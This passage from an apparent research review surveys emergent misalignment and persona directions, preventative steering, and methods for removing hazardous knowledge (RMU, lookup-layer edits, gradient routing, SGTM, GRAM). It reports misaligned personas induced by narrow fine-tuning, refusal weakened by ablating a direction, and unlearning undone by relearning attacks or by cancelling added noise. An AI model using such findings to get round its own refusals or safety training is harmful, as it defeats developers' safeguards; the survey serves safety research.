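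Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found much less sharing between directions in Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors in a language model tend to point in similar directions whatever the text is about, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Correcting for this reduced the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The insecure-code and medical directions still had a similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between directions from repeated runs of the insecure-code training. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction didn't help. The directions seem to be partly shared, but how much depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

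### How small can the weight change be?

Much of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + sBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. At rank one, the addition has the same form as a ROME edit.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-one adapter. A change this small could hardly create a malicious character from nothing, so it more likely strengthens something the model already has. Drake and Eberstadt give some support for this. A classifier could detect their misalignment direction in the base model, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

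The effect isn't always robust, though. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice and to resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad training worked again.

A larger adapter doesn't necessarily cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks, and also by adjusting all its weights. The last column compares the average change in the model's vectors with the misalignment direction:

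| Training | Misaligned answers | Cosine similarity with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so training produces insecure code through the malicious persona instead. This explanation fits the table, but the pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions, where misalignment stayed low at every rank.

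Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. When all the weights were trained, about 22 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researchers kept only the largest components of that weight change and then added more, misalignment returned gradually. Although a tiny weight change can make a model malicious, ordinary training may do so through a large, widely spread change.

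### Predicting and limiting a shift

Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors partly as a way to monitor fine-tuning. A researcher runs the same prompts through the model before and after training, subtracts the average vectors to get Δ, and measures how far the model has moved along a trait:

movement = Δ · u

In the table above, more movement goes with more misaligned answers, as it should if movement is a useful warning signal. But the table covers only one model and four kinds of training. Rao and colleagues tracked a different signal, sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which didn't consistently match behaviour. Some of the outcome may be predictable before training starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow training to predict its alignment scores afterwards.

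Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Since the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model without the trait.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on training data that encouraged flattery or made-up answers. They steered one layer at a time, for example layer 20 for flattery and layer 16 for made-up answers in Qwen2.5 7B. Without steering, training raised the trait scores from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. The first two columns of figures show the scores after training with the strongest steering. The last shows how often harmful requests succeeded against the models trained on made-up answers:

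| Model | Flattery | Made-up answers | Successful harmful requests, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering limited the shift, but usually by much less than the name suggests. It did little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths.

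The side effect on refusal was much larger. The vector for made-up answers changed refusal more than it changed made-up answers. Tang and colleagues point out that training on this data seems to have weakened refusal, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. Flattery steering had smaller and less consistent effects, and in Llama it let slightly more harmful requests succeed on the same test. Each result comes from a single training run.

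Subtracting the misalignment direction during training can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent. Subtracting random directions caused no increase. Training had apparently compensated for the subtraction, and the compensation remained once the steering stopped. Ablating the direction during training on insecure code worked better in the 32B model. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0 percent were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent after ablating a random direction.

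### What post-training keeps and what it changes

If the assistant and the malicious persona both have roots in the base model, other tendencies might too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of several models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed between the base and chat models. In Llama, a probe trained on the base model classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as the chat model's own probe, with differences of under four percentage points. The base model's direction worked just as well for steering the chat model's true-or-false answers. Causal tracing located facts in nearly the same places in both models, although the researchers set the weaker half of the range to zero before comparing, which would hide small differences.

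The direction concerns whether a model represents a statement as true. It doesn't show where dishonesty sits, because a model can assert a statement that it represents as false. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made models more likely to deceive, but they didn't look for the layers involved.

Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tried each on the finished chat model:

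| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Finished chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Version trained only on example answers | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly reflect some other feature of those requests. The result is still a useful contrast with truthfulness, where the base model's direction worked almost as well as the post-trained model's own.

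The kind of post-training also affects the refusal direction. In 2026 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, training on example answers and training on preferred and rejected answers produced similar refusal directions. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples produced a clearly different direction in all three models. The reasoning also changed the text the models learned from, so the training objective may not be the whole cause of the difference.

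### The readable layer, the steerable layer and the weights

Like emotion, personality can be easier to read than to steer. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fits a direction at each layer to characters' scores on the Big Five personality traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the same traits in which linear directions worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors.

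Haseeb and Tahir's experiment shows that steering can change a model's behavior without revealing where the trait is stored in the weights. They traced misalignment at layer 23 because the trained and original models differed strongly there. Steering at that layer also made misaligned answers more common. In the sports model, though, the difference was marginally larger at layer 35, and they say that their choice of layer doesn't identify where misalignment first arises.

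The important heads were lower, at layers 18 and 21, but their weights aren't necessarily responsible either. The adapters had changed both attention and MLP weights, so those heads might only be passing on a change made in lower layers.

Drake and Eberstadt found that rank-32 training on insecure code changed the weights in a direction that lined up with the misalignment direction 3.7 times as strongly as chance would predict, compared with 1.7 times for training on secure code. This links the weights to the persona more directly than steering does, but it doesn't identify a particular layer. A more direct test would be to restore the original weights one layer at a time and see when the misaligned behavior disappears.

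## Can dangerous knowledge be removed by editing the layers that look it up?

Researchers have a better idea of where models store facts than where they store character traits. If MLP layers in the lower and middle part of a network supply most facts, a developer might be able to remove dangerous knowledge by changing only those layers. Experiments have had some success removing simple facts about athletes this way. Removing a dangerous capability is a much larger task, and there is little evidence yet that editing these layers can do it.

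### What counts as removal

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it, so one test isn't enough. Successful removal should meet four conditions:

1. The model doesn't give the answer, whatever the wording or format of the question.
2. Probes can't read the answer from the model's internal vectors.
3. The answer doesn't come back in a relearning test.
4. The model keeps its other knowledge and abilities.

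The relearning test comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). If a model has unlearned 100 unrelated facts, for example, the researchers retrain it on 50 of them and ask about the other 50. The retraining data contains nothing about those other facts, so if the model can answer again, the information must still have been in its weights.

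The first and fourth conditions are hard to meet together because facts are connected. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call it "superficial unlearning" when a method leaves connected knowledge it should have erased, or erases unrelated knowledge.

### Scrambling the model's vectors

The best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge doesn't involve finding where the model stores it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to produce a meaningless internal vector whenever it reads hazardous text. The training minimizes

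loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of |h′ − cu|² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of |h′ − h|² over the tokens of ordinary text

Here h′ is a token's vector at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h is the corresponding vector in the original model. u is a fixed random vector of length one, c sets the length of the meaningless target vector, and α sets how much the loss on ordinary text counts. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text with the vector (1, 2) then has a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61, and training pushes its vector towards the target. On ordinary text, any change from the original vector adds to the loss.

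RMU changes weights only in a layer that developers choose in advance (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B) and the two layers below it. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the vectors in earlier layers made it hard for later layers to process them, so the method can work even if the facts are stored elsewhere.

Their benchmark, WMDP, contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. They used RMU on the first two subjects, with biology papers and documents from GitHub as the hazardous text and Wikipedia as the ordinary text:

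| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Linear probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for jailbreaks got answers out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This test used only one prompt per subject. Accuracy fell sharply on basic virology and computer security, which a developer would usually want to keep, and this loss is not visible in the overall MMLU scores.

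### How much RMU hides

Li and colleagues acknowledged that changing three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it. An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found this was largely true of Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned model added a large, meaningless signal to its residual stream. When the researchers cancelled this signal, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71 percent of its lost score on biosecurity and 45 percent on cybersecurity.

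The rest of the knowledge could not be recovered. The researchers suspected that RMU had also repurposed neurons that the model needed for these subjects, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the gibberish arises because pushing vectors towards a random target makes the model less confident about every next token.

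These results make the failed probes much weaker evidence that the knowledge had been removed. The probes' inputs were vectors full of noise, so the probes could miss knowledge that the weights still contained.

RMU also did badly in relearning tests. Deeb and Roger compared it with training on false answers and with gradient ascent, which makes the right answers less likely. For knowledge from pretraining, relearning recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes an evaluation in which unlearning was no more robust than safety fine-tuning. If that is right, much "unlearning" resembles refusal, in that the model keeps the knowledge.

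How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that people use through a company's servers, where the company can apply unlearning after any customer's fine-tuning. This doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers still use RMU and WMDP's multiple-choice questions as a standard comparison, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), but those questions test only the first condition for removal.

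### Editing the fact lookup layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether edits last longer if they target the layers that look facts up. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The facts were which sport each of 1,567 athletes played (basketball, baseball or football) and CounterFact statements that the models already completed confidently.

To find the lookup layers for athletes, they trained probes to predict the sport at each layer and picked the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so they worked backwards from the output. They used patching to find attention heads and MLP layers that affected the answer directly, and took these to be extracting the fact. Then they looked for MLP layers that affected the answer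 through those components, and treated these as the lookup layers.

For comparison, they selected the same number of weights by output tracing, their term for methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer. These methods included causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. They also edited random components, all the MLP layers, and the whole model. Every version used ordinary gradient training, with extra terms in the loss to preserve other facts and performance on general text.

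In one task, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. All the versions in the table still answered at least 98.5 percent of questions about other athletes correctly:

| Weights changed | Right sport, original wording | Right sport, multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
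| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The attribution patching result shows why the format of the question matters. The model never gave the right sport when asked in the original wording, but it chose the right sport in 77 percent of multiple-choice questions.

The lookup edit did far better, but its score of 11 percent is suspiciously low, since a model that knew nothing about these athletes should have scored about 25 percent by guessing among the four options. All the athletes the model was meant to forget played the same sport, so it may have partly learned to avoid the word "basketball".

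Another task avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues randomly reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two sports, so avoiding a single word wouldn't help. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other versions by more than 40 percent at producing the new answer. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple choice, and they caused slightly fewer mistakes about similar facts.

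For the relearning test, the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 20 percent figure probably means the models were still giving the false answers they had learned.

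Editing the lookup layers works clearly better than editing the layers picked by causal tracing, but not clearly better than editing without picking a location. In the same test, editing the whole model, all the MLP layers or random components gave results close to those of the lookup edits. The other tasks don't settle the question. When all the forgotten athletes played basketball, retraining the models on half of them let the models infer that the rest did too. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7 percent, which left almost nothing to compare.

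Guo and colleagues also trained probes on unedited athletes and used them to read the sport from the vectors of edited ones. After edits based on output tracing, the probes still detected the original sport in early layers, with accuracy peaking at almost 100 percent. The probes detected the original sport least often after lookup edits, and the new sport appeared earlier in the network. In Gemma-2-9B, however, editing the whole model or all its MLP layers worked about as well as lookup edits.

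### Why a change to lookup should last longer

If an edit affects only the attention heads that extract an athlete's sport, the lookup layers still add "basketball" to the athlete's vector, and a multiple-choice question may cause other heads to extract it.

Retraining can also repair extraction easily, because the same heads extract the sport for many athletes. Once they work again for half the athletes, they are likely to work for the rest. Lookup is different because one athlete's sport has little to do with another's. If an edit has really removed both facts, relearning one shouldn't bring back the other.

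A further experiment suggests that unrestricted training tends to target extraction. Guo and colleagues kept a model's weights fixed and trained a mask to switch some of them off until the model gave false answers to CounterFact prompts. When the mask could cover the whole model, it switched off 1.3 percent of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.1 percent of those in the lookup layers.

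The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that most of the lookup happens in the chosen layers. The researchers found attention heads above layer 2 that also affected how easily a probe could read the sport, but excluded them because they might have had another function. If models have redundant paths to a fact, as Hochman and colleagues found, editing one set of layers could leave another path intact.

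### Does the right location make a difference?

In natural models, nobody knows for certain which weights store a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got around this by putting the facts in chosen weights themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, and a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors:

1. Train the model on 90 percent of the questions, with no restriction on which weights change.
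2. Train it on the remaining 10 percent, but change only a random tenth of the value vectors in its MLP layers.
3. Make it unlearn those questions by changing either the same value vectors or a different random tenth.

Unlearning in the right place worked no better than unlearning in the wrong place. Across four methods, including RMU, every difference was small enough to be due to chance (all p-values were above 0.3). When the MLP layers were trained directly to match the outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forgotten facts, changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones.

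This is strong evidence that a model can forget a fact even if training doesn't change the weights that store it. But Lee and colleagues, who measured how much each model forgot and how much else it kept, didn't test whether the facts came back after relearning.

On WMDP, *CLUE* (2025) reports that localized methods preserved other abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' result, but *CLUE* compared localized methods with broader fine-tuning, while Lee and colleagues used random regions of the same size. The two results could both be right if changing fewer weights does less damage wherever those weights are.

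In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did test whether planted information came back. They trained OLMo models of one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided the people into groups, and confined each group's details to its own 5 percent of the weights. They could then score how well an unlearning method targeted the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a method given the right location scored 0.915.

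The researchers then retrained the models on the details of other invented people and asked for each forgotten email address 200 times. Many of the addresses resurfaced in models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both choose a location before making changes. Fewer resurfaced with SimNPO, which doesn't choose a location, and the fewest resurfaced with the method that used the right location. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO did just as well as that method.

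AlphaEdit's leaks are weak evidence about relearning, because it hadn't removed the addresses. Before any retraining, the smaller model still got 63 percent of the address tokens right. The method that edited the right location also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain all of its advantage.

The two experiments suggest that changes almost anywhere in a model can suppress a fact, but that lasting removal may require changing the weights that store it. To test this properly, researchers would need to apply the same method to those weights and to others, then try to make the model relearn the fact. Both teams also planted information in randomly chosen weights, and pretraining may store information differently.

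Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied knowledge that two models already had. They identified vectors in the weights that encoded particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. This is better evidence that the location of an edit matters, although the study tested individual concepts rather than whole areas of expertise.

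Other features of the model and the edit may matter as much as location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and three unlearning algorithms on different models, and found less collateral damage in models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that relearning easily reversed changes along the directions in which the model's vectors vary most, but changes along directions in which they vary little largely survived. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses evidence about storage as only one input when choosing which weights to update, and allows that choice to change during unlearning.

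### From facts to a dangerous capability

Each fact in Guo and colleagues' experiments linked an athlete's name to one of three sports. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is much more complex. Li and colleagues describe developing a biological weapon as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. Each stage requires many facts and the ability to plan a procedure and work out why it failed.

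The lookup layers are harder to find for knowledge such as advice on a failed experiment, which might run to several paragraphs with no single subject or answer to trace. The probes for athletes worked because there were only three possible answers, and the patching method needed a right answer to compare with a wrong one.

Editing the lookup layers could leave many skills intact, since Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that these depend more on attention than on MLP layers. Developers would usually want to keep skills such as planning an experiment and finding errors, which are useful in ordinary research. But a model with these skills could still use a removed fact if someone supplied it in the prompt.

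The model might also infer the erased fact from related ones. Edits often fail to change the facts that follow from the one they target, so many related facts may remain. Reasoning before answering helped the models in Calderon and colleagues' study recall facts they couldn't give directly, but those facts were still encoded, so this doesn't show that models can reconstruct erased facts.

A developer could remove the related facts too, but this soon damages useful knowledge. RMU had already damaged the model's knowledge of basic virology when its target was hazardous biology. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. They suggest giving most users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists, the original.

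Testing whether a capability has gone is also difficult. The WMDP questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous material, because publishing it would be a risk. To check that these questions were a fair substitute, Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. The model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the effect of RMU extended to more sensitive facts.

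They also point out that a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score isn't conclusive either, since the model might do better if it had time to reason, were given some of the missing facts in its prompt, or were retrained a little. A more convincing test would give the model whole tasks with several steps and allow it all three kinds of help. Neither Li and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues ran such a test.

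## Can training decide in advance where dangerous knowledge is kept?

Boglioni and colleagues could target the right weights because they had decided before training which weights would hold each person's details. A developer might likewise reserve a small part of the network for dangerous knowledge, train the model so that the knowledge collects there, and delete that part before release. Nobody would have to search the trained model for it. In models of up to five billion parameters, this has worked about as well as leaving the dangerous text out of training, and it has removed more of the knowledge than leaving text out did when the developer could label only some of the dangerous text. But the tests so far measure how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone build a weapon.

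### Leaving the text out

Data filtering is the simplest way to control what a model learns. A classifier flags documents on the dangerous topic, and the developer trains the model on everything else. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for models whose weights anyone can download. Models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning attacks better than models that had unlearned the topic after training. This makes sense, because retraining can't uncover knowledge that never entered the weights.

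The weak point of data filtering is the classifier. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous biology, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8 percent of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous text.

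Missed documents may also matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant across model sizes. If the same is true of hazardous documents, larger training sets will need more accurate filters. Filtering also produces a single model with fixed knowledge, so a version for virologists would need a second training run.

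### Gradient routing and absorption

During training, the gradient measures how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error, or loss. Ordinary training uses it to adjust every weight after every batch of text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the adjustment depend on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × m × gradient

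where m is a mask that the developer sets for each combination of text and weight. Suppose a weight is 2, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.5. With m = 1, the weight moves to 1.95 as usual. With m = 0, it stays at 2, so the model learns nothing from that text in that place. The mask affects only learning, and the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked learning in layers 6 to 18 except through a single entry of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento also ranked near the top, although the researchers had applied the block only to "California". Changing that entry while the model ran steered its text towards California.

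Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled examples first create useful features in the assigned region, which then help the model predict related unlabelled text. Because those predictions are already fairly good, little error remains to train other weights to do the same. Absorption could be very useful to a developer whose classifier misses some dangerous documents. With data filtering, what the model learns from a missed document can be stored anywhere in the network, whereas with gradient routing much of it may end up in the region the developer will delete.

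To test this, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, a fifth of which were about trees and forests, and tried to remove its ability to predict that fifth. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers and routed words typical of the tree stories to the new neurons. After training, they deleted these neurons and repaired the damage with a few steps of training on other stories. When some of the tree stories had no label, this method removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 tree stories. When all of the tree stories had labels, filtering resisted retraining best.

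Deletion also damaged the rest of the model. In a story about a kind girl named Lily, the model wrote that she saw "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

DEMix, an older design used for comparison, showed no absorption. It gives each kind of text its own complete MLP and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled tree stories never passed through the tree MLP, so the features there could not help predict them. This fits the proposed explanation that absorption requires the assigned region to be active when the model reads unlabelled text.

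Cloud and colleagues also tried a more realistic topic in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". After deletion, repair and brief retraining on two virology documents, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before on hazardous biology papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation lowered the first figure only to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in those papers. However, the comparison favours the method, because the repair used about 4,000 passages of web text and so gave the model much more chance to recover on ordinary text than on virology.

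### Removing a language and a subject

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their first test, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in every layer. The label on a piece of text determines how the model trains on it:

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Topic to remove | All | Only the reserved weights |
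| Safe to keep | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| None | All | All |

Masking the gradients on the unwanted topic keeps that knowledge out of the other weights. Switching off the reserved weights on safe text trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients at the activations. This also blocks part of the signal that lower layers learn from, and it still lets the unwanted topic change the second matrix in each MLP layer. SGTM lets the signal pass through normally and blocks only the weight updates.

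The first test used a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The researchers left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses documents. Even when only a small share was unlabelled, the model learned much more Spanish with filtering than with SGTM. SGTM also left less Spanish in the model and damaged English less than the older form of gradient routing did, however many labels were missing.

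Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish got into the other weights by comparing SGTM with ordinary training:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to predict Spanish equally well / unlabelled Spanish tokens that SGTM trained on

When a fifth of the Spanish had no label, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. With filtering, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

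This experiment also gave more direct evidence of absorption. The researchers showed new text, without any masking, to an SGTM model trained with perfect labels and measured how strongly each group of weights would change. Spanish text would mainly change the reserved weights, and English text would mainly change the others. But those other weights would change by similar amounts for both languages, so the separation there was much weaker. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

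They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Here the label noise was natural, since an article about a drug or a river may contain some biology without counting as a biology article. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The figures show how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a developer wants a high number for biology and low numbers elsewhere:

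| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filters have negative scores on general knowledge because the models trained for the same number of steps, so more of those steps went to general articles. SGTM's penalty of about 6 percent could cost a great deal of money in a very large training run.

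By these figures, the weak filter seems to offer a good trade-off, since it removed nearly as much biology knowledge as SGTM and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in this setting. They argue that frontier models learn so efficiently that they could learn something dangerous from even a few missed documents, but the models in the study are too small to show this. But when models were compared at the same loss on related subjects, SGTM always left less biology knowledge behind. It had a similar advantage in a repeat of the experiment with military topics.

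The relearning results are more impressive. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of half biology and half other text until it predicted biology as well as the original did:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The whole Wikipedia dataset contains only about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker would need the equivalent of two-thirds of those tokens to undo SGTM, but about a tenth to undo RMU, which scrambles a finished model's vectors.

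SGTM might resist relearning partly because it is a slightly worse model overall. To check this, the researchers retrained filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was no better than SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the weak filter did. SGTM's loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had only hidden some of the biology. SGTM therefore seems roughly as hard to reverse as filtering.

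In principle, one SGTM training run could produce two models, one with the reserved weights deleted and one that keeps them for trusted users. However, the settings that removed biology best left the model poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent. Looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30 percent, and the penalty after deletion was still 88 percent.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

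Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for supplying many versions of a model from one training run. The researchers, mostly at the firm AE Studio, worked with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), places several small MLPs beside the main one in each layer, one for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the layer computes

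output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on. The other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. If the main MLP gives (1, 2) and the virology module gives (0, 3), the output is (1, 5) with only the virology module on and (1, 2) with all modules off.

During training on virology text, the main MLP and the virology module make the prediction together. The module learns from all of this text, but the general weights learn from only some of it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during this step, but in the main experiment they still learned from about half of the sensitive batches. This is a compromise, because in a small test model, letting them learn from every sensitive batch improved general performance but left much more knowledge of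 the sensitive subject in the model when the module was off. On ordinary text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model performs consistently whichever modules are active later.

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. They then find the point at which its loss matched that of the model they are testing:

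compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to reach that loss / its total training steps

One test used a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With the relevant module turned off, the model predicted stories about deadlines as well as the ordinary model did after 61 percent of its training, which is a compute ratio of 0.61. A model trained without those stories had a ratio of 0.65.

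It would be wrong to conclude that the model still has 61 percent of its knowledge about deadlines. Much of what it needs to predict such a story is ordinary English, which it learned from other stories. The score from filtering is therefore a better standard than zero. The averages for the story model show how closely GRAM matched it:

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
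|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA added to a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Training used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each sensitive subject. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one.

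GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The retraining attack was fairly weak because it used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1.3 percent of the model's original training text on each. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

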